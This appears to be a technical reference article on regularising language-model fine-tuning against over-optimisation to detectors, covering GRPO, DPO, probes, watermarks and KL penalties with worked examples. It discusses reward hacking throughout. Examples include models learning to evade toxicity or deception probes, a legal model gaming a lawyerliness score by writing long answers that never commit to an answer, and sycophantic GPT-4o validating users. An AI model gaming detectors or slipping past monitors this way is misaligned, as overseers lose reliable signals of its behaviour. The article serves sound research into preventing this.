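# Regularisation against over-optimisation to detectors in language model fine-tuning

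## Detectors as training targets, and what over-optimisation means

When developers fine-tune a language model to satisfy an automated detector, such as a toxicity classifier, the model can learn to score well without becoming less toxic, or can score well only by writing badly. Regularisation here means adding a term to the training objective that limits how far the model is optimised for the score. The most common form is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning.

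*MarkTune* (Zhao, Wu and Block, 2025) defines a language model as a function from prompts to probability distributions over responses. The model writes a response by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with probabilities that depend on the prompt and the tokens before it. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further towards a narrower goal, which moves probability from some responses to others. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

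### Detectors and their error rates

A detector is an automated classifier that scores a text, or the activations behind it, for some property. The property itself, such as actual toxicity, is called the target property. Most detectors read text. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, used a toxicity classifier that gives scores between 0 and 1, and they counted scores of 0.5 or higher as toxic. They also built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. Each of their probes is a logistic regression on the average activation in one layer of Gemma-3-1B, a small open model from Google, while it writes a reply. Probes are appealing because some behaviour is hard to detect from text alone. For example, a lie can read exactly like an honest statement, but the model's activations may still differ.

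A threshold turns a detector's score into a verdict. Suppose a toxicity detector gives four toxic comments the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four harmless comments 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments it flags.

| Threshold | Toxic comments above it | Harmless comments above it | TPR | FPR |
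|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

AUROC describes the detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. Here the toxic comment scores higher in 13 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

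All of these figures come from a particular collection of texts. The same detector can have quite different error rates on other texts, including those a model produces after fine-tuning.

### Three ways for a score to enter training

The most direct use of a detector's score is as a reward. A text classifier reads discrete tokens, and no gradient passes back through the choice of a discrete token. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason developers typically use reinforcement learning, which needs only the score.

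A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt, scores them, and gives each an advantage: its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely, in limited steps and usually with a penalty for leaving the reference model. In symbols, for responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

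$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so if the less toxic replies in a group also happen to be vaguer, training reinforces vagueness too.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, trained models this way to rewrite abusive comments politely. The policy wrote four candidates for each comment, and the reward added a classifier's probability that the candidate was non-toxic to a measure of how much of the original meaning it kept. Without the second part, a bland sentence about something else would have earned a high reward. A different toxicity classifier, not used in the reward, classified 96.0% of their Llama model's rewrites as non-toxic, against 86.1% for the same model after supervised training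 alone.

A score can also act as a label. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. It adjusts the policy so that the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model, and it adjusts most where the policy has the order wrong. For a response $y$ to a given prompt, let $\ell(y)$ be the logarithm of its probability under the policy $\pi$ minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the loss is

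$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y^+) - \ell(y^-)]\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ a coefficient that sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back.

People usually supply the labels, but a detector can do it. Wehner and Fritz drew five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments from the untuned model, marked the reply with the lowest toxicity score as chosen and the one with the highest as rejected, and ran DPO on the pairs. With a probe as the labeller, the share of toxic replies fell from 0.23 to 0.14. With the text classifier as the labeller it fell to 0.11. The comparison slightly flatters the text classifier, because the same classifier also decided which replies counted as toxic at the end. (They ran each condition once, and measured toxicity on 100 prompts.)

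The detector in this arrangement scores only text from before training, so the policy can't find the detector's weak spots by trying new outputs on it. Those weak spots still affect the labels, however, and Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on training from human feedback, lists DPO-style methods among those that over-optimise.

Probes allow a third route, since activations are continuous numbers and a gradient can pass through them. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's output to an ordinary supervised loss:

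$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \lambda \cdot p_{\text{probe}}(h).$$

Here $L_{\text{LM}}$ rewards the model for predicting the training text, $h$ is the average activation, $p_{\text{probe}}(h)$ is the probe's estimate of toxicity from that activation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The probe stays frozen while the model changes. The method is meant for a developer who wants a model to learn the information in an unfiltered scrape of social media without picking up its toxic style. The penalty gave modest protection. Training on toxic comments raised the model's toxicity rate from 0.22 to 0.38 without it and to 0.35 with it.

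A reward measures how bad a response was, while the gradient of a probe also gives the optimiser the direction in which to move the activations to lower the probe's score. Moving them in that direction is not guaranteed to make the reply any kinder.

### Satisfying a detector and avoiding one

In these toxicity experiments, the policy had to avoid triggering a detector. Developers use deception probes the same way, penalising the model whenever the probe detects dishonesty. In other cases, the policy has to trigger the detector.

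Watermarking is the main example of using a detector as a training target. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that lets someone with a secret key recognise a model's text. Zhao and colleagues build on GaussMark, which adds a little random noise to some of the model's weights and uses that noise as the key. To test a text, the detector computes the direction in which changing the original model's weights would make the text more probable, then measures how closely that direction aligns with the key. If the text is independent of the key, this statistic follows a standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. Their method, MarkTune, uses the statistic as the reward in GRPO and adds a regularisation term to protect the quality of the text.

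Training a model to satisfy a detector and training it to avoid one differ mathematically only in the sign of the score. The more important difference between the two examples is whether the property exists independently of the detector. A watermark is defined by its test, so text with a higher statistic is easier to recognise, and the false positive rate on text unrelated to the key stays at 1% however long the training runs. The risk is that over-optimisation makes the writing worse. Toxicity and deception exist whether or not anyone has built a detector for them, so the score can improve while the text remains just as toxic or deceptive.

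### What over-optimisation is

Let $d$ be the detector score, with its sign chosen so that training increases it, and let $g$ measure what the developers want, which is the right result on the target property in text of good quality. Let $D$ and $G$ be the averages of $d$ and $g$ over the policy's responses. Early in training, both tend to rise. Over-optimisation is continuing to train after increases in $D$ no longer bring increases in $G$.

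Researchers cannot compute $G$ directly, which is why they need a detector. They estimate $G$ from human judgement, answer keys where these exist, or a held-out detector, which they keep out of training and use only to check the result.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call the difference between the true objective and its stand-in the proxy gap. They attribute the turning point to strong optimisation, which drives the policy towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. On such outputs, the evaluator's scores follow superficial signs of quality. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, argue that the evaluator's errors grow because the policy keeps changing while the evaluator stays fixed. They list length, formatting, certain phrases and emojis among the surface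 features that policies exploit.

The literature also uses "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" for much the same problem. Some definitions are stricter than the one above and require the true objective to fall. The looser definition seems better for detectors. If training greatly improves a model's deception score but leaves the model exactly as deceptive as before, the training has failed even though the true objective did not fall, and the model may be more dangerous because people now trust it.

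The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), the best-known experimental study of the effect in language models, traces that wording to a 1996 text by Keith Hoskin. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that optimising a proxy first raises and then lowers the true objective with high probability across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

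Over-optimisation is a tendency and does not always occur. *Features as Rewards* (2026) used a probe as the reward for reducing a model's hallucinations, and the probe appeared to rank outputs about as well after training as before. During training, the probe read the untrained model's activations, so the policy could influence the score only through the text it wrote.

### What it is not

People sometimes confuse over-optimisation with overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on those and badly on new ones by the same measure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes this from over-optimisation, in which the policy really has improved at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old. Testing on new prompts will therefore expose overfitting but not over-optimisation, so long as the same detector does the scoring.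 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treats overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. That is fair, but the remedies differ, because more training prompts help against overfitting but don't correct a detector that measures the wrong thing.

Detector error exists before anyone trains a model against the detector. If 20% of a model's replies are toxic and the detector catches 95% of those, the error is the 1% of all replies that are toxic and unflagged. If the model is then trained until the detector flags nothing, it might have become harmless, or it might have moved all its toxic replies into the style that the detector already missed. The reward is the same in both cases, but in the second the detector's TPR on this model has fallen from 95% to zero, even though the detector's parameters have not changed. Over-optimisation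 is the growth, under training, of the share of replies that are toxic and unflagged.

Yu and colleagues admit that their rewriting models deal poorly with implicit toxicity, such as an insult without a rude word in it, and they blame a shortage of such examples in the training data. This is a blind spot, and it would count as over-optimisation only if training had made implicit insults more common, which they did not measure.

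Training can also damage a model. Too high a learning rate, or too narrow a set of examples, can make it worse at everything, whether or not the detector score rises. One way to check for this is to measure the model on material unrelated to the detector. Wehner and Fritz tracked perplexity on Wikipedia text (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better) and found it was about 37 after all of their DPO runs, whichever detector had supplied the labels. A policy can pass this check and still be over-optimised, because a model that predicts good text well may still generate bad text.

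### Two forms: degeneration and evasion

Over-optimisation takes two forms, and they call for different checks.

In degeneration, the text itself stops making sense. Lambert gives the example of a model that answers with the word "JavaScript" over and over, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes policies that repeat rare tokens because a quirk in the reward model gives those tokens high reward. *Reverse Constitutional AI* (2026), which aimed to generate toxic text as data, found that training on a toxicity reward alone led to what it calls semantic collapse. Degeneration is fairly easy to catch. A person can see it at a glance, and automatic checks find much of it, provided they are not part of the training loop. *RL-IF* (2026), for instance, tests the fluency of a detoxified model with GPT-2 Large, which was neither the policy nor the reward, and counts repeated four-token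 sequences.

In evasion, the text stays fluent and still has the target property, but the detector doesn't flag it. Wehner and Fritz raise this concern about probes, warning that a model may learn to get past a particular monitor and continue the behaviour in a form that the monitor can't detect. When training is meant to instil a property, evasion means that the detector reports the property when it is absent. Checking samples for fluency doesn't reveal evasion, because the samples read well. Revealing it requires a separate measurement of the target property, which may not exist for something like deception.

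On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that wrote fluently but validated almost anything users said. It had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When one user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model called this incredibly powerful. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert, the offline benchmarks had looked good and users in trials had preferred the new version. Some expert testers said it felt off, but the release checks did not test for sycophancy. Users' ratings are a looser signal than a purpose-built detector, but training on them led to the same kind of failure.

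### A measured case

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, set out to produce over-optimisation and log it as it happened. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. Their detector was a formula that scored how lawyerly a response looked. It counted citations, legal jargon and words, compared each count with the untrained model's, and combined the results with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. Correctness did not affect the score, but they recorded it separately as a "true reward" of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

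Over roughly 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 separate questions, the model changed as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with an answer line | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when it did answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
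| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |

The flat true reward hides most of the damage. It scores a correct answer as +1, a wrong answer as −1 and no answer as 0. Before training, the model was right on 50% of questions and wrong on 40%, for an average of +0.10. Afterwards it was right on about 7% and wrong on about 4%, for an average of +0.03. The average barely changed because the loss of correct answers was largely offset by the drop in wrong ones. The "true" measure chosen for such a study can therefore hide the failure just as the proxy does.

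Missing answers account for the whole fall in accuracy. If the trained model had been no better than before on the questions it did answer, overall accuracy would have been 0.061, close to the 0.072 that Sahoo and Shenk observed. They also take this as evidence that the model had not simply lost the ability to reason about law, but acknowledge that the evidence is thin. The accuracy of 0.657 on answered questions is based on about 35 answers, with a confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.79. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy on answered questions fell from 0.54 to 0.20, or one right answer out of five.

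The prompt asked for the answer on the last line, but generation stopped at 256 tokens, so responses that ran longer were cut off before the answer. The formula rewarded extra length up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold, and responses grew from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half. The policy may have learned to avoid committing itself, or it may only have learned to write at length and run out of room. Testing a higher limit would distinguish between these explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that for later work. They also ran the experiment with only one random seed. In either case, the formula favoured the longer responses, scoring a bare "Answer: Yes" at about −1.1 and the average response late in training at about 1.0.

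In one pair of outputs, on a question about a consumer contract, the untrained model gave the correct answer in two words. The trained model wrote 203 words of clear English, without citations or jargon, explaining what a severability clause does, but never answered the question. This mirrors evasion, in that the text scored high for legal quality without doing the legal task.

Training penalised the policy throughout for moving away from the reference model, with a coefficient of 0.02. At step 45 of 476, the logged KL divergence, the usual measure of that distance, was less than 0.01 nats. By then, accuracy on the 84 questions had dropped to 0.333, from 0.500 at step 15.

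## How a KL penalty limits over-optimisation

Sahoo and Shenk's legal model over-optimised despite a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Whether such a penalty works depends largely on how its coefficient compares with the differences in reward.

### The objective and its best policy

For a single prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for a response $y$, which here is the detector score. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

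$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \quad\text{where}\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence is computed by sampling responses from the policy, dividing each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. It is zero when the two models agree. A policy that always gives one response, which the reference model gives 2% of the time, has a divergence of ln 50, or 3.9 nats. The penalty subtracts β times the divergence from the reward. At β = 0.1, each extra nat therefore lowers the total unless it comes with at least 0.1 of extra reward.

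Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied this objective to GPT-2. One of their rewards was a detector, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews to score how positive a text was. The policy had to continue passages from novels, and they expected it to produce incoherent text if they optimised the classifier's score without a constraint. They used the penalty to preserve variety, to keep the policy near the texts on which the reward is valid, and to supply the coherence and relevance that a reward for style ignores.

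The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. Following Rafailov and colleagues, write both terms as one average over the policy's responses:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values do not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns it into one:

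$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

Substituting this back gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. The probability of each response under $\pi^*$ is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by an exponential of the score and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent, with a sequence of steps in place of a single response.

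The last equation also shows how far a policy falls below the best possible objective if training stops short of the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that this shortfall exactly equals β times the policy's divergence from $\pi^*$. At β = 0.01, a policy one nat from the optimum loses only 0.01. Real runs do stop short of the optimum the formula gives. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their sentiment classifier by drawing many continuations from the reference model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training samples, their policy still got clearly less reward than the optimum at the same divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap.

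### How much more likely an output can become

An exploit, in what follows, is a response that scores well without having the target property or without being any good. The formula limits how common one can become. $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, so it cannot be smaller than $e^{r_{\min}/\beta}$, and therefore

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \le e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}.$$

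If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, no response can become more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as it was under the reference model. An exploit that the reference model writes once in a million responses therefore stays below about 2.2% of responses. With β = 1, the limit is a factor of about 2.7.

Because the limit is exponential, the protection disappears quite suddenly as β falls. Suppose the one-in-a-million exploit scores 1 and everything else scores 0. The best policy then produces the exploit 2.2% of the time at β = 0.1, 50% at β = 0.072 and 99.8% at β = 0.05.

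The worst case is when honest responses earn no reward, but they usually earn some. Whether an exploit takes over depends on how much more reward it earns than they do. If honest responses score 0.9 and the exploit scores 1, then at β = 0.1 the exploit's probability relative to theirs rises by a factor of only 2.7.

In the legal experiment, β was 0.02, and a typical response late in training scored about 2.1 points higher than a bare answer. The formula therefore allows the probability of the long response relative to the bare answer to grow by a factor of $e^{105}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{45}$, so the penalty imposes practically no limit. GRPO's scaling of advantages changes the effective β, but by far too little to matter here. Whether a coefficient of 0.02 is large or small depends on the scale of the reward.

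### Three outputs, worked through

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a penalty of the right size helps and a weaker one does harm. A model has three possible outputs. The reward is 0.6 times true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that the detector has learned to score highly.

| Output | Reference probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Reward |
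|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Expected quality under the reference model is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743. Reward and quality are positively correlated on the reference model's outputs, so this detector would probably have passed a check before training. But the exploit has the highest reward, so a model trained without a penalty ends up producing only the exploit, and quality falls to 0.40.

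Gans gives only that starting value and that limit. The values for particular βs are this reference's own calculation. At β = 0.04, the method is to multiply each reference probability by $e^{r/0.04}$ and rescale. Only differences in reward matter, so it is easier to measure them from the good output's 0.62:

- good: 0.49 × $e^{0}$ = 0.4900
- mediocre: 0.49 × $e^{-0.14/0.04}$ = 0.49 × 0.0302 = 0.0148
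- exploit: 0.02 × $e^{0.02/0.04}$ = 0.02 × 1.6487 = 0.0330

These sum to 0.5378. Dividing by the sum gives probabilities of 0.911, 0.028 and 0.061, and an expected quality of 0.911 × 0.9 + 0.028 × 0.6 + 0.061 × 0.4 = 0.861. The same steps for other values give:

| β | Good | Mediocre | Exploit | Average reward | Expected quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
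| 1 | 0.523 | 0.455 | 0.022 | 0.557 | 0.753 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.911 | 0.028 | 0.061 | 0.617 | 0.861 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Limit at 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

Average reward rises steadily down the table, but quality peaks near β = 0.04 and then collapses. The good output gets 0.14 more reward than the mediocre one, while the exploit gets only 0.02 more than the good one. A moderate β lets the large difference, which is real, shape the policy and mostly suppresses the effect of the small one, which is spurious. Once β is well below 0.02, the small difference dominates, and below about 0.008 the policy is worse than the untrained model. Lowering β from 0.04 to the limit of zero adds only 0.023 of reward and removes more than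 half of the quality.

A developer sees the reward and KL columns but not the quality column, so they have to choose β another way, for example by testing how easily a judge can tell the policy's text from the reference model's.

### The solution as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the weight of the evidence, and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Training with the penalty then approximates that posterior with a neural network.

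The match is exact when β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of $p(y)$, the probability a detector assigns to the text being inoffensive. Then $e^{r(y)}$ is $p(y)$, and $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive, assuming the detector's probabilities are right. With β = 0.1 the weight becomes $p(y)^{10}$, which would be the correct update if ten independent detectors had each returned the same result. Because there is only one detector, its mistakes are also counted ten times. On this reading, setting β too small means trusting the detector too much. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly says that a strong penalty gives a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to taking the evidence as absolute truth.

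The Bayesian reading also explains the example of the toxicity detector from the previous section, which missed one of the 20 toxic replies in every 100. If the detector never flags a harmless reply, 81 replies pass, of which 80 are harmless and one is toxic. Conditioning the reference model on a pass therefore gives a policy that writes toxic replies 1/81, or 1.2%, of the time. Without a penalty, this policy scores the same as one that writes only undetected toxic replies. With any penalty, the best policy keeps the reference model's ratio of 80 to 1 among the replies that pass, because they all have the same score.

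Korbak and colleagues use the same framework to argue that a penalty would be necessary even with a perfect reward. Without one, maximising reward puts all the probability on the highest-scoring response, or splits it among responses that tie. A model that always gives the same reply is undesirable, even if that reply is the best one. They also distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one in training. Over-optimisation to a detector is mostly the first kind of failure, since training does approach its target, but that target gives the detector's scores too much weight.

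They acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in one large experiment, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it offers little guidance on choosing β. A more practical objection is that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping training once the divergence reaches a chosen level, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes. In the experiments it cites, the penalty increased proxy reward at the same divergence but did not increase true reward. This is a serious reason not to treat the formula as a guarantee. The formula describes where training would settle, but a developer who stops early is relying on the path training takes before it settles.

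### Why the penalty runs in this direction

KL divergence is not symmetric. The version above, called reverse KL, averages over the policy's responses. Swapping the two models gives forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference model's responses.

An identity in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows what reverse KL does:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

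$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy, so one part of the penalty decreases as the policy's responses become more varied. The other part increases as responses become less probable under the reference model. This second part is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million response, 27.6 nats for a one-in-a-trillion response, and infinite for a response the reference model could never produce.

Suppose that 10% of the policy's responses are gibberish that the reference model writes once in a million times. Reverse KL is then 1.06 nats and forward KL is 0.11. If the reference model writes the gibberish only once in a trillion times, reverse KL rises to 2.4 nats, while forward KL stays at 0.11. Forward KL barely depends on how unlikely the gibberish is under the reference model, because it is an average over the reference model's responses, which almost never include gibberish.

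The direction of the KL penalty changes the best policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the optimum for both directions. With forward KL, the probability of a response is $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda - r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is a constant that exceeds every reward and makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million exploit scores 1, everything else scores 0, and β = 0.1. Reverse KL limits the exploit's probability to 2.2%, whereas the forward formula gives 90%, and would give nearly the same for a one-in-a-trillion exploit. Forward KL penalises the policy only for giving too little probability to ordinary text, and leaving 10% for ordinary text keeps that penalty smaller than the gain in reward.

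One weakness of reverse KL is that it tolerates a loss of variety. If the reference model writes half its replies formally and half casually, a policy that drops the casual half has a reverse KL of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the forward KL would be infinite. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes this contrast and reports that reverse KL worked better for training a small Qwen model on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than was useful there. For open-ended writing, that variety might be worth keeping.

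*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* argues that the penalty prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few outputs, since $\pi^*$ gives some probability to every output the reference model can produce. This is true but weak, because that probability can be tiny. In the three-output example at β = 0.01, the mediocre output's probability is positive but less than one in a million.

### Estimating the penalty token by token

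Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so training estimates the divergence from sampled responses. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-ratio is the sum of the token log-ratios. Suppose the policy gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.4 and 0.3. The log-ratios are 0.69, 0 and 1.10. Their sum is 1.79, or ln 6, because the policy is six times as likely as the reference model to produce this response. At β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts 0.18 from the reward.

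Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older relative of GRPO, usually applies the detector score only at the last token and subtracts β times the log-ratio at every token, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes. Although the score is for the whole response, the penalty applies at the tokens where the policy departed from the reference model. The paper used β = 0.05, and reduced it to 0.0325 for larger reward models, which the authors expected to be harder to over-optimise.

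The effect of a KL penalty depends on how it is implemented. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared two estimators of reverse KL in *A Comedy of Estimators*. K1 is the log-ratio, and K3 is $\rho - 1 - \log\rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Both are correct on average, but K3 is never negative and varies less between samples. A developer can subtract either one from the reward, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it directly. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with each combination of estimator and placement.

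| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable, best results |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in several runs |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of a forward KL at each token | Stable, weaker results |

A correct estimate of the KL divergence can have the wrong gradient because changing the policy also changes which responses it samples, and differentiating the estimate on a fixed sample misses that effect. For K1, the gradient computed this way averages to zero, so putting K1 in the loss adds noise without penalising divergence.

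Using K3 in the loss, as GRPO popularised, does not optimise the stated objective. Shah and colleagues show that its gradient equals that of a forward KL divergence at each token, so the growth limit derived above does not apply to GRPO in this form. For a one-token response, the 90% calculation applies directly, and the penalty does almost nothing to limit a rare exploit. This may partly explain why penalties in GRPO runs sometimes seem to have so little effect, although I know of no experiment that isolates this cause.

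Shah and colleagues' tasks could not show this, because they rewarded correct answers and so gave the policy no faulty detector to exploit. Lower values of β gave better results on these tasks, as expected when the reward is right. On Qwen with β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training material. On Llama the order reversed, with 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

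Logged KL values also need careful interpretation, because many GRPO implementations average the penalty over tokens instead of summing it. If the legal experiment did so, its logged value of just under 0.01 nats, recorded when responses were about 136 tokens long, would correspond to as much as 1.4 nats for a whole response.

### The same coefficient in DPO

DPO has no separate penalty term, but its β is the one in the objective above. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ expresses the reward through the policy:

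$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z.$$

Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a labeller prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(y^+) - r(y^-))$. Only the difference in reward matters, so the intractable term with $Z$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and maximising the likelihood of the labels gives the DPO loss from the previous section.

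If labellers prefer one response to another 90% of the time, the implied difference in reward is ln 9, or about 2.2. The best policy multiplies the preferred response's probability relative to the other's by 81 when β = 0.5, and by about 3.5 billion when β = 0.1.

A fixed detector ranks the same two responses the same way every time, whereas a person might choose differently on another day. A preference of 100% implies an infinite difference in reward, so the DPO loss on such a pair keeps falling as the policy raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, whatever the value of β. Wehner and Fritz labelled their toxicity pairs with a fixed detector. The short training and the need to fit many pairs with one network presumably limited their policies more than β did.

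### Three premises

The case for a KL penalty against over-optimisation can now be stated as an inequality. Let $E$ be the set of all exploits. Adding up the growth limit over them gives

$$\pi^*(E) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(E)\; e^{(r_{\max}-r_{\min})/\beta}.$$

If the right-hand side is small, exploits make up a negligible part of the best policy's output, and the rest is ordinary text from the reference model, reweighted towards higher scores. This result is good if three premises hold.

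**Exploits are rare under the reference model.** This assumption concerns their combined probability, so many individually rare exploits can still be a problem. Rarity also lowers the required β only slowly, because the β needed to limit an exploit depends on the logarithm of its probability. If an exploit scores 1 and everything else scores 0, it makes up more than half the output once β falls below 0.22 when the reference model writes it once in a hundred responses, or below 0.072 when it writes it once in a million. Making the exploit 10,000 times rarer therefore allows a β only three times smaller. In the legal experiment, the assumption was doubtful even before training, when one response in ten already lacked an answer line.

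Whether the reward from an exploit is bounded depends on how the developer turns a detector's output into a reward. Suppose a toxicity classifier gives an honest reply a 0.99 probability of being harmless and an exploit 0.999. If the reward is the probability itself and β = 0.1, the exploit's probability relative to the honest reply's rises by a factor of 1.09. If the reward is the log odds, which Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment, it rises by a factor of 11 billion. The classifier and its ranking of texts are the same in both cases. Log odds have no upper limit, so the reward for an odd string can outweigh the penalty at any fixed β if the classifier gives that string a probability close enough to 1.

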